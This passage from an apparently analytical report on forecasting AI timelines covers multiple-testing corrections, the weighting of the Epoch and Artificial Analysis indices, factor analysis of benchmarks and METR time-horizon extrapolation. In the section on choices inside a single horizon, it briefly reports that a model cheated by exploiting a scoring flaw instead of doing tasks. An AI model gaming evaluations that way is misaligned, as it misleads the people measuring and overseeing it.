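3. Build an artificial history of the same length by drawing past periods at random, with repeats allowed. Draw them in blocks of consecutive periods, because neighbouring periods tend to be alike, and use the same periods for every candidate.
4. In that history, compute V* = maxₖ √n (f̄ₖ* − f̄ₖ), where f̄ₖ* is the candidate's average in the artificial history. Subtracting f̄ₖ removes the candidate's actual advantage, so V* shows how good the best candidate can look by luck.
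5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which V* is larger than V.

The procedure tests every candidate specification on the same artificial histories, so two nearly identical specifications get similar scores in each history, and including both hardly changes the maximum score. It therefore accounts for correlation between specifications without requiring an estimate of how many independent tries there were.

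White tried the reality check on 3,654 ways of predicting daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Each was a regression on three of 29 technical indicators. Over 758 trading days, the best one predicted the market's direction correctly 54.7% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the baseline. Tested as if it were the only candidate, it had a p-value of 0.0036. The reality check gave 0.204, so a search that large could easily have produced such a result by luck. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests and caps the result at 1, would have given 1.

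The procedure also lets one forecaster continue another's search. The second forecaster needs the data, the baseline, the list of resampled periods, and the best result so far in the real history and in each artificial one, but not the details of the specifications the first forecaster tried.

White's method assumes the process is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and it needs a long record. AI forecasters have neither. Someone who backtests three-year-ahead forecasts from 2019 onwards has only two full, non-overlapping periods, 2019 to 2022 and 2022 to 2025, and no resampling method can make up for having so few.

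Another weakness of White's test is that it simulates luck as though every candidate were exactly as good as the baseline. A forecaster who adds a hundred wild specifications can therefore make a good one look unimpressive, because the wild ones sometimes win in the artificial histories. Peter Hansen addressed this in *A Test for Superior Predictive Ability* (2005). He divided each candidate's average advantage by its own standard error, so that erratic candidates can't dominate the maximum. If a candidate is worse than the baseline by more than √(2 ln ln n) standard errors, he also keeps its disadvantage in the artificial histories, so it rarely wins there. That cutoff is about 1.9 standard errors with n = 758 forecasts and about 1.35 with twelve. Like White, Hansen resamples past differences in performance, and he makes essentially the same assumptions about them.

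Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, measure how often a search picks a poor specification. They argue that withholding one stretch of data tends to be unreliable for investment backtests. They use a table with a row for each past period and a column for each specification, and cut the rows into an even number of blocks. With 16 blocks, they use eight to pick the best specification and the other eight to check it, which can be done in 12,870 ways. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these divisions in which the specification picked on one half scores below the median on the other. It is around 50% if no specification has a real advantage, and near zero if the same one keeps winning.

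This estimate of the probability of backtest overfitting needs no model of how the scores arise, but it does assume that the blocks are comparable and that the table includes every specification tried. It is also crude for AI timelines, because twelve frontier models in six blocks of two give only 20 ways to split the blocks in half. All but one of those splits use some later models to choose the specification and some earlier ones to check it, which a real forecast cannot do. A low probability shows only that the choice of specification is stable. If every specification uses the same mistaken threshold, the probability can be close to zero while all the dates are wrong.

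### Finding the date at which a trend changed

People who claim that AI progress has sped up usually choose the date of the change by looking at the chart. A test that treats this date as fixed in advance doesn't account for the other dates they could have chosen.

To test for a change in growth at a single date, the forecaster computes average growth before and after it, divides the difference by its standard error, and squares the result. If the date was chosen independently of the data, the ordinary 5% critical value is 3.84, which corresponds to a difference of 1.96 standard errors.

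In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993), Donald Andrews worked out how to correct for trying every date. He computes the statistic for each date in the middle 70% of the series, so that there are enough data on both sides, and keeps the largest value. The 5% critical value for that maximum is 8.85 (later corrected to 8.68), compared with 3.84 for a single date chosen in advance, so the difference has to be about three standard errors instead of two. If growth is constant, an analyst who picks the best date in a long series but still uses 3.84 will find a change about 40% of the time.

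Suppose growth increases by 2.5 standard errors, which gives a test statistic of 6.25. That is significant if the forecaster chose the date before seeing the scores, for example because a new training method came out then, but not if they picked it from the chart.

Bonferroni would again be too strict. With 100 observations there are about 70 candidate dates, so the critical value would be around 11.5. The supremum test can use a lower value because moving the date by one observation barely changes the statistic. White cites Andrews's test as a case where the chance of detecting a real change increases with the length of the series, even though the number of candidates also grows.

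Andrews's critical values are for long series of growth rates that vary around a steady average, so they don't apply to a line fitted directly to rising scores or to a series of only a dozen models. A forecaster in either situation can instead generate several thousand artificial series with constant growth and realistic noise, then search each one for the best break date. The threshold is the test statistic that only 5% of these series exceed. The same method works for almost any search that a forecaster can write down as a fixed procedure.

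### Pooling instead of correcting

Gelman and colleagues reject the starting point of most of these methods. They argue that hardly any effect in social science is exactly zero, so false positives are a less serious problem than getting an effect's sign wrong or badly misjudging its size. They also object that the usual corrections only widen intervals, when it would be better to shift the estimates themselves.

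Their alternative is a hierarchical model, which treats related quantities as draws from a common distribution and uses the data to estimate how spread out that distribution is. Each estimate then moves towards the common average:

pooled estimate = average + B × (own estimate − average), with B = σ_θ² / (σ_θ² + σ_y²)

Here σ_θ is the spread of the true values and σ_y is the measurement error. If most of the apparent variation is noise, B is close to zero and the estimates are almost equal. The difference between any two estimates shrinks to B times its original size, but its standard error shrinks only to √B times its original size, so fewer differences are significant.

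They tested this with a simulation based on a study of exam coaching in eight American schools, in which the true effects varied only a little from school to school. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of 1,000 simulations, and the hierarchical model did so in 5%. When ordinary tests found a significant difference, they correctly identified which school had the larger effect only 63% of the time, compared with 89% for the hierarchical model. So pooling does much the same job as a correction, and it also improves the estimates.

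Pooling works well for one part of a timeline, the growth rates of similar benchmarks. Suppose scores on five such benchmarks have been rising by 8, 12, 15, 18 and 27 points a year, each with a standard error of 6, and all are 60 points below the threshold. The variance of the five rates is 51.5. Measurement error accounts for 36 of that and real differences for the other 15.5, so B, the share due to real differences, is about 0.3. Pooling then lowers the fastest rate from 27 to about 19 points a year. A forecaster who picked the fastest benchmark would put the event 2.2 years away without pooling and 3.1 years away with it. The estimate of B is rough with only five benchmarks, but the adjustment is in the right direction.

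A simple hierarchical model works much less well for the other choices in a timeline, because it assumes that, before seeing the numbers, nobody has a reason to expect one quantity to be larger than another. That is reasonable for five similar benchmarks, but not for thresholds of one month and ten years of work, or for anchors based on one human lifetime and on the whole of evolution. Gelman and colleagues likewise would not treat 120 combinations of outcome, treatment, sex and ethnic group as interchangeable, and they say such cases need more research.

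This simple pooling also assumes that the measurement errors are independent. The 243 specifications in the earlier example all use the same data, so their agreement doesn't count as 243 separate pieces of evidence. A hierarchical model can't account for specifications the forecaster left out, either.

Even Gelman and colleagues say a Bonferroni correction "may not be such a bad idea" for Kanazawa's claim that attractive parents have more daughters, because real differences in the sex ratio are usually below one percentage point, so the null hypothesis is nearly true. They would still prefer a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a judgement of how large such effects tend to be. One such analysis gave only a 58% probability that attractive parents have more daughters at all. A correction also makes sense for claims that a fitted index predicts better than equal weights, since the true advantage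 is often close to zero. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) cites Gelman and colleagues' argument in a field closer to AI forecasting, but describes the question of multiple Bayesian comparisons as "still unclear".

### Matching the remedy to the search

A forecaster who fixes one specification before seeing the data needs no correction. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false success, however many other tests would have been possible. But the forecaster has to fix everything, including which models to leave out and what to do if a benchmark reaches its maximum score. Preregistration, which means publishing these choices beforehand, lets other people check. For other searches, the remedy depends on what the forecaster was choosing:

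| What the forecaster did | Remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ran one specification fixed in advance | None | All choices made before seeing the data |
| Tested a few separate claims, where any false one would be costly | Holm | The number of tests, including unreported ones |
| Screened many benchmarks for further study | Benjamini-Hochberg | The number of tests, and independence or suitable positive correlation |
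| Picked the best of many forecasting methods | White's reality check or, with many poor candidates, Hansen's test | Past errors of every candidate, and a long, stable record |
| Chose a specification by backtest | The probability of backtest overfitting, from Bailey and colleagues | Scores for every specification in comparable periods |
| Looked for the date when growth changed | Andrews's supremum test, or a simulation if the series is short | Growth rates that vary around a steady average, or a realistic model of the noise |
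| Estimated one growth rate from several similar benchmarks | A hierarchical model, as Gelman and colleagues recommend | No prior reason to expect one benchmark to grow faster |
| Chose among different curves or thresholds | No p-value correction; publish the date from each defensible choice | A list that includes choices the forecaster dislikes |
| Made choices after seeing the data and kept no record | No exact correction; test the forecast on new data | Results that did not exist when the forecaster made the choices |

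## How do current capability indices set their weights, and do they predict held-out results?

The Epoch Capabilities Index and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index each give a model a single score, but they set their weights differently. Epoch's index has no list of weights and instead derives each benchmark's influence from the scores themselves. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, publishes a percentage weight for every test in its index. Neither organisation tunes its weights to match an outside outcome such as revenue or a date. But both choose which benchmarks to include, and that choice can change an index as much as an explicit weight would.

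### What the Epoch index estimates

Ho and colleagues fit the equation score = σ(α(C − D)) to known benchmark scores. They estimate a capability C for each of 179 models, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each of 38 benchmarks, which makes 255 numbers. The fitting procedure starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty that discourages extreme values.

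The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D, and so every predicted score, unchanged. Halving all the capabilities and difficulties while doubling all the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing point of water at 0 and the boiling point at 100. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is σ(1.60), or 83%.

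Fixing two numbers leaves 253 parameters to estimate from 1,324 scores, or about five scores per parameter. That is far better than estimating five weights from twelve models, but only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark have a score. The average model has seven scores, and some have only four. The newest benchmarks are a particular problem because hardly any model does well on them yet. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

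The useful sample for a forecast is even smaller, because the trend line uses only models that set a new record when they came out. Scores for other models help set the scale but add no points to the line.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index it now publishes instead uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability. The index also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Its scale now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, which implies about 440 parameters. Each model needs at least four scores, so those parameters are estimated from at least 1,056 scores.

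The ranges are wide enough to matter. In a table from Epoch AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a 90% range of 142.6 to 147.3. The same page puts frontier growth at 14 points a year, so the range covers about four months of progress.

### Weights that follow from the fit

The benchmarks do have weights in this method, although nobody writes them down. Suppose the difficulties and slopes are settled and only one model's capability remains to be estimated. Each benchmark on its own would imply some value for it, which is the capability at which the curve gives exactly the score that the model got. Least squares strikes a compromise among these values. Near the solution, and ignoring the small penalty, the compromise is a weighted average in which

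weight of a benchmark ∝ [α p(1 − p)]²

where p is the score that the curve predicts for that model. The part in brackets is the steepness of the curve at that point. It is largest when the model gets about half the questions right and close to zero when the model gets nearly all or nearly none of them right.

A benchmark's weight therefore depends on which model is being measured. *Methodology* gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes: 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. If these were the only two benchmarks and Epoch AI still used least squares, their shares of the weight would be:

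| Model's index score | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 145.4 | 87% | 13% |
| 165 | 8% | 92% |

A model that scores 165 on the index should get about 98% on ARC-AGI, so a better model could hardly score higher. It should get only 83% on WeirdML, where a better model still could. The shift is smaller in the current version of the index, which assumes less noise in scores near 0 or 100%.

This is a sensible way to weight benchmarks, since a benchmark can't measure abilities beyond its upper limit. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes it as giving "more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal". But "signal" here means agreement with the other benchmarks. If models' scores on one test don't follow their scores on the rest, the fit treats the difference as noise and gives that test less weight. That is right if the test is badly made, but wrong if it is the only test that measures something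 AI needs to transform the economy.

Index builders have the most discretion in choosing which benchmarks to include. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would stay the same.

Epoch AI also makes some adjustments before the fit. It found errors in 43% of the problems in the easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, so it rescaled the scores so that a raw score of 57% counts as 100% and a raw score of 30% becomes 53%. The correction is reasonable, but it is a human decision that affects a benchmark that matters most for the strongest models.

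Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons among the inputs to its index. A forecaster who extrapolates the index and the time horizons separately and finds that they agree is therefore counting some of the same evidence twice.

Ho and colleagues checked how much the choice of benchmarks matters. They refitted everything 100 times, each time leaving out a random subset of the benchmarks. The frontier's median growth was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. They also compared benchmarks on which major AI companies had reported results with those on which they had not. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks with company-reported results. That is between two and three months of progress, and a difference that large could easily arise by chance.

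These are good signs, but removing benchmarks at random tests only those already in the pool. Ho and colleagues say the pool probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and dropping a few benchmarks at random won't correct that.

### Weights that an operator sets

The Intelligence Index is a plain weighted average. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gives agent tasks 30%, coding 20%, general ability 30% and scientific reasoning 20%. A single test of long office projects, AA-Briefcase, has 15%. The methodology page for version 5.0.1 instead lists weights of 25% each for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

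These weights are free parameters set by judgement, and small differences between models can depend on them. On version 4.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are tied at 53. Astra is 7.1 percentage points ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work and has a weight of 10%. Raising that weight to 20%, by taking 10 percentage points from a test on which the two models score equally, would put Astra 0.7 points ahead overall.

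Changing the tests has much larger effects. GPT-6 Astra reportedly scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3. Other models' scores fell too, which is the best evidence that the drop came from the new tests rather than a change in the model. Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 with 63 when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched that version in August, and now scores 51 on version 4.3. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released in June, and now scores 50.

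The lists of tests in each version make it fairly clear that scores fell because the tests changed. Artificial Analysis built version 4.1.1 from nine tests. By version 4.3 it had dropped two, replaced a third with a harder edition, and added three more. The new tests and the harder edition together have 40% of the weight. If everything else stayed the same, a fall of 8 to 12 points would require scores on that 40% to average 20 to 30 points lower than on what they replaced.

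That is plausible. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a science test, because the best models were already close to the maximum score. One of the tests it added was GDP.pdf, on which the highest score was Astra's 33.2%. The same update changed some of the grading and re-anchored two of the rating scales, so the change in tests may not explain the whole fall. If the reported 61 is right, the update also moved Opus 5 from two points ahead of Astra to two points behind it.

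If a forecaster joined the versions into one series, the best score would fall from 63 to 53 within about a month. To get a usable trend, they would need scores for old and new models on the same version.

The Epoch index handles new tests better. When Epoch AI adds a hard benchmark, the fit assigns it a high difficulty rating, and the models' estimated capabilities stay roughly the same as long as enough models have taken both old and new tests. Past scores can still shift slightly when new data are added.

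### Filling gaps in the score table

The simplest way to test an index is to predict scores withheld from the fit. Ho and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation. They divided the scores into ten parts, fitted the index to nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. The predictions had an R-squared of 0.86 and a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Back-calculating from another fit statistic they report suggests a typical error of about 7 points on the scores used for fitting. The difference is a sign of some overfitting, but most of the pattern carried over to the withheld scores.

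Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100% gave almost the same accuracy. So these data can't show which shape is right, although either one works for filling gaps.

Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score implied on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves recognising places in images, several Claude models did worse than expected, while Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies concentrate on different skills. This matters because many timeline forecasts use a coding threshold, and a general capability index could reach a given level earlier or later than coding ability does.

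Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index could predict METR's time horizons. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models that had both measurements and tested it on the rest, which gave an R-squared of 0.85. FrontierMath alone gave 0.97, but they discount that figure because it came from only about ten models. The median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified gave a negative R-squared, meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average, even though the time horizon mostly measures software work.

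### A forecast and its backtest

Ho and colleagues base their forecast on a trend line that rises 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Their forecast of 4.4 for October 2028 would be roughly 190 on the current scale. This conversion assumes that the Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Epoch AI uses as an anchor is the June 2024 version.

Their conversion to working time needs some care. The formula is

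time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

At a capability of 4.4, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work. The reported 17 weeks match the formula only if the capability is 4.5 and a week is counted as 168 hours. Those hours equal about 17 of METR's 167-hour working months. Raising the capability by 0.1 units lengthens the time horizon by about 45%, so small differences in the index produce large differences in working time.

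The slope also depends on which models go into the fit. Ho and colleagues left out models from before 2023 because there were few scores for them. Including those models lowers the estimated growth to 0.42 units a year. They acknowledge that this choice adds a degree of freedom that "risks overfitting the data", and they publish both results.

In a backtest, Ho and colleagues checked what the same method would have predicted at the start of September 2024. Its forecast for the following year was slightly too low, probably because OpenAI released that same month the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that set a record after the cutoff was a reasoning model. According to Epoch AI, the frontier of its index has since risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning. When Ho and colleagues kept the older models in the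 fit, the forecast was even further below the actual result.

They chose this date because they expected it to be about the worst one for their method. That is more honest than picking an easy date, and a small miss on a hard test is mildly encouraging. But the result is weak evidence about the method's usual error. A forecast from one start date has one main source of error, which here was the arrival of reasoning models. If the forecast is too low after three months, six months and a year for the same reason, those misses amount to little more than one observation.

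A backtest whose start date was chosen in hindsight to be difficult shows roughly how large the error could have been in this period. A start date in early 2025 would probably have produced a smaller error, because the forecaster would already have seen reasoning models. Neither backtest measures the average error or shows what effect the next surprise will have, especially if it slows progress.

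The backtest may also have been easier than a real forecast. If the capability estimates came from the full fit, as the description suggests, scores from 2025 helped determine the estimates for the 2023 and 2024 models on the trend line. A forecaster in September 2024 would not have had those scores. A stronger test would run from many start dates and refit the index each time, but the main data begin in 2023. Setting aside a year to establish a trend leaves room for only one or two separate one-year forecasts.

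### One general factor, mostly

Any index of this kind assumes that a single number can describe a model reasonably well. Factor analysis is the standard way to check that. Psychologists developed it after noticing that pupils who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others. It describes each score as a sum of a few hidden quantities, called factors, plus something specific to that test:

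standardised score = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + remainder

The f's are the model's levels on each factor. The λ's, called loadings, measure how strongly the benchmark depends on each one.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this to a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The copy covered 421 configurations, each a model at one setting for how much it reasons, on twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were economic, meaning they imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that use tools. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

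The largest component accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units of variance, one per benchmark, while random tables of the same size hardly ever produced a component above 1.79. The second accounted for 0.91, less than random tables often produce. Under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance, there is only one factor, so the economic benchmarks don't form their own.

A single extracted factor accounts for all of the common variance (the variation that benchmarks share) by definition, so Zhu extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was. Their squared loadings summed to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the first factor accounted for 7.79/10.45, or 74.5%, of the common variance.

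The number of factors depends heavily on the rule used to choose it. A different criterion gave four factors on the same data. Zhu also cites earlier studies that found three factors in 29 models and eight in 60 models, using other benchmarks and rules.

### How much of the factor is release date?

Benchmarks agree partly because newer models do better on all of them. Release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). To see how much agreement remained without this trend, Zhu removed the linear effect of release date from each benchmark and repeated the factor analysis. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

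The threshold that Zhu had set in advance was 15. Zhu reported the test as failed, although two other specifications passed:

| Specification | Cases | Drop in share (points) | Reaches 15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every configuration (main analysis) | 96 | 14.9 | No |
| One row per underlying model | 89 | 24.1 | Yes |
| Configurations with known training computation | 58 | 16.5 | Yes |

The original plan had named one row per model as the main analysis, so Zhu could have gone back to it and reported a pass. Zhu instead kept the failure and reported all three results, which lets readers see how much the verdict depends on the specification.

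The difference between 14.9 and 15 means very little, though. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are consistent with no drop and with one twice as large as the threshold. Zhu also says the threshold came from misreading an earlier thesis. The plan was deposited publicly only afterwards, so the evidence that it came first is file timestamps, which put it 59 minutes before the data. Zhu accepts that this is weaker than a registry's record.

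### Predicting a hidden benchmark

Zhu's other test asked whether several factors predict an economic benchmark better than one overall average does. For each economic benchmark in turn, the procedure was:

1. Hide that benchmark and divide the 96 configurations into five groups.
2. Use four of the groups to estimate three factors from the other eleven benchmarks.
3. Use the same four groups to learn how the factors relate to the hidden benchmark.
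4. Predict the hidden scores of the fifth group, and repeat until every group has had its turn.
5. Do the same with the plain average of the eleven benchmarks in place of the factors, and compare the squared errors.

Estimating the factors again each time matters, because otherwise the configurations in the test would have influenced the factors used to predict them.

The plain average already explained 77% of the variation in the hidden economic scores, and three factors explained 81%. With each benchmark scaled to a variance of 1, the squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The typical miss fell about 9%, from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations. Predictions clearly improved for three of the four economic benchmarks. For the fourth, a test of agents that use tools, the interval for the improvement included zero.

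These results come from ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its weights towards zero. A closely related linear method gave nearly the same gain. But under two methods based on decision trees, which predict by repeatedly splitting the data into groups, three factors did worse than the plain average by 0.23 and 0.18. These losses are several times larger than the gain under ridge regression.

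Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they had smaller errors whether they used the factors or the average. This is reasonable, since 96 cases are few for decision trees. But the plan had not specified a method, so Zhu made one more choice after the data were available. The fairest conclusion is that extra factors help a little if the relationship is close to linear.

The gain averaged 0.048 on the other eight benchmarks, slightly more than on the four economic ones, so it was not specific to economic work. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. The test therefore doesn't show that academic benchmarks alone can predict economic ones.

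The plain average of the eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, while the first factor, which combines the same benchmarks with fitted weights, explained only 11% when used alone. This supports the case for equal weights. Part of the gap probably comes from how Zhu extracted the factor, since Zhu notes that the data determine its direction only weakly. Even so, weights that describe existing scores well can be poor at predicting scores on another benchmark.

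### From a hidden benchmark to a future date

Zhu's test and the cross-validation by Ho and colleagues both predict missing scores in an existing table. Zhu split the configurations without regard to release date, so the procedure could use models from 2026 to predict the scores of a model from 2025, whereas a forecaster has no data from later models. Estimating missing scores accurately doesn't show that a method can predict when models will reach a given score.

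The uncertainties also differ, because an error in a growth rate accumulates every year, while an error in predicting a hidden score has no particular reason to grow with time. By the conversion formula above, a time horizon of one working month corresponds to a capability of about 3.74. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had 2.65. At 0.67 units a year, the top of the interval for the slope, the gap closes in about 1.6 years, and at 0.45 it takes 2.4 years. Predicting every hidden score perfectly would not narrow that range, because it comes from the scatter of the frontier models around their trend. The range also assumes that the trend continues, which it did not do in the backtest.

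An older approach comes somewhat closer to a real forecast. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto reduced a table of benchmark scores to a few components, much as factor analysis does. Ho and colleagues describe these components as rising linearly with the logarithm of training computation within a model family. Zhu adds that they could also help predict performance on agent tasks. Developers know how much computation they plan to use before training a model, so this relationship can provide some information about models that don't exist yet. Predicting a date still requires forecasting how much computation developers will buy and how quickly their algorithms will improve.

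## How far does the date move with the curve, the time window and the threshold?

METR's time horizons form a single series, so a forecaster who extrapolates them has no benchmarks to weight. The choice of curve, time window and threshold can still move the forecast almost three years earlier or later.

### One series in three windows

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new horizons from an enlarged set of 228 tasks and gave doubling times for three time windows. Suppose the best model now has a horizon of 16 hours. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is then log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings away, and a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) is log₂(2,000/16) ≈ 7.0 doublings away.

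| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Wait for one month | Wait for one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 665 days | 3.7 years |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 443 days | 2.5 years |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 300 days | 1.7 years |

Changing the time window scales the whole wait until the threshold is reached, so it moves the date more when the threshold is further away. The date moves by one year for the one-month threshold and by two years for the one-year threshold.

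Each window is a reasonable choice. The long one covers several changes in how companies build models, and the next few years may bring more. The short one reflects current methods but contains few models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, gave a doubling time of seven months as its main result and mentioned a faster trend from 2024 only as a possibility. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that possibility rested on six data points. The same post contains a forecast that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. METR's January tables give an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the doubling time since 2024.

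The doubling time also depends on the tasks. On METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, it was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. The doubling times for the two longer windows have changed little since then. Poleg lists later METR fits of about 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023.

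Newer models provide a rough test of the three windows. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January table. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 283 days later. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 gives Astra a horizon of 14 hours with the trend since 2019, 24 hours with the trend since 2023, and 49 hours with the trend since 2024. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The update found that models such as Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). If that means 40 hours, the trend since 2024 came closest. A METR researcher had made a similar comparison in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, calculating that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied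 a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

This favours the recent trend, but it is only one comparison. METR had also added longer tasks in the meantime, so the two horizons don't come from quite the same test.

Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is between METR's January figures for the windows starting in 2023 and 2024. At that rate, a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 would reach one month in April 2027 and one year in May 2028. Press reports often leave out the window. Both Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describe METR's original chart as showing a doubling every four months, but METR's main figure at the time was seven months.

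### Choices inside a single horizon

The starting point is uncertain too. If a different analysis multiplies the latest horizon by c and leaves the doubling time alone, the date moves by

log₂(c) × doubling time

The table applies this to choices that METR and others have reported, with the choice of threshold for comparison.

| Choice | Size of change | Days at 88.6 per doubling | Days at 196.5 per doubling |
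|---|---|---|---|
| METR's correction of March 2026 | up to 20% | 29 | 63 |
| Curve fitted to successes and failures | 1.5-fold | 52 | 115 |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% | 65 | 145 |
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3-fold | 106 | 236 |
| One-year or one-month threshold | 12-fold | 317 | 704 |
| How to score cheating | at least 24-fold | 406 | 900 |

The last row refers to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026 METR gave it a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The highest figure is already past the one-month threshold, while the lowest is 3.9 doublings short of it.

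The first three rows come from a note that METR (2026) published in March. METR had been using a penalty that made its fitted curves too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The note also describes eleven other ways to turn successes and failures into a horizon. METR's own curve and these eleven alternatives, each used with or without the public tasks, in three time windows and with two thresholds, give 144 specifications. Many of those would give nearly the same date, and METR found that reasonable choices generally stay within its published intervals. But those intervals are very wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports one of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a range of 3.7 doublings.

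The result for Opus 4.6 shows how much the curve can matter. METR assumes that success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, and estimates the steepness separately for each model. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower and lengthens the model's horizon, the task length at which the curve reaches 50% success. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved.

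METR then tested the curves on families of tasks that it had left out of the fit. A curve with the same steepness for every model predicted the results best. METR concluded that estimating a separate steepness for each model adds noise that outweighs the benefit, a similar problem to the one with free weights. With the shared steepness, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

The doubling time is less sensitive to such choices. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because multiplying every horizon by the same number raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. One possible bias remains untested.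 If METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, long tasks would look shorter than they are, which would make the slope wrong.

Some parts of the trend also rest on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that the leading models moved through in 2025. One of the METR paper's main authors wrote in a January 2026 METR note that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements.

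### Exponential and sigmoid curves

All these dates assume that growth stays exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid instead, which is an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The fit used METR's horizons for 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It placed the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025.

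A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection. METR's estimates for o3 and Grok 4, the leading models released just before and after the inflection date, were 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling must have been around 200 minutes. METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, two months before the date on the paper. That estimate alone could not rule out the ceiling, because its interval began at 110 minutes. But the interval for Opus 4.6 begins at 5 hours, so newer models have clearly exceeded the ceiling.

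Ge and colleagues' preferred model is harder to test. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, on the theory that each technology levels off and a new one has to take over. The first sigmoid inflects in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The model's projections stay close to METR's until about July 2026, so one could hardly distinguish the two models using earlier results.

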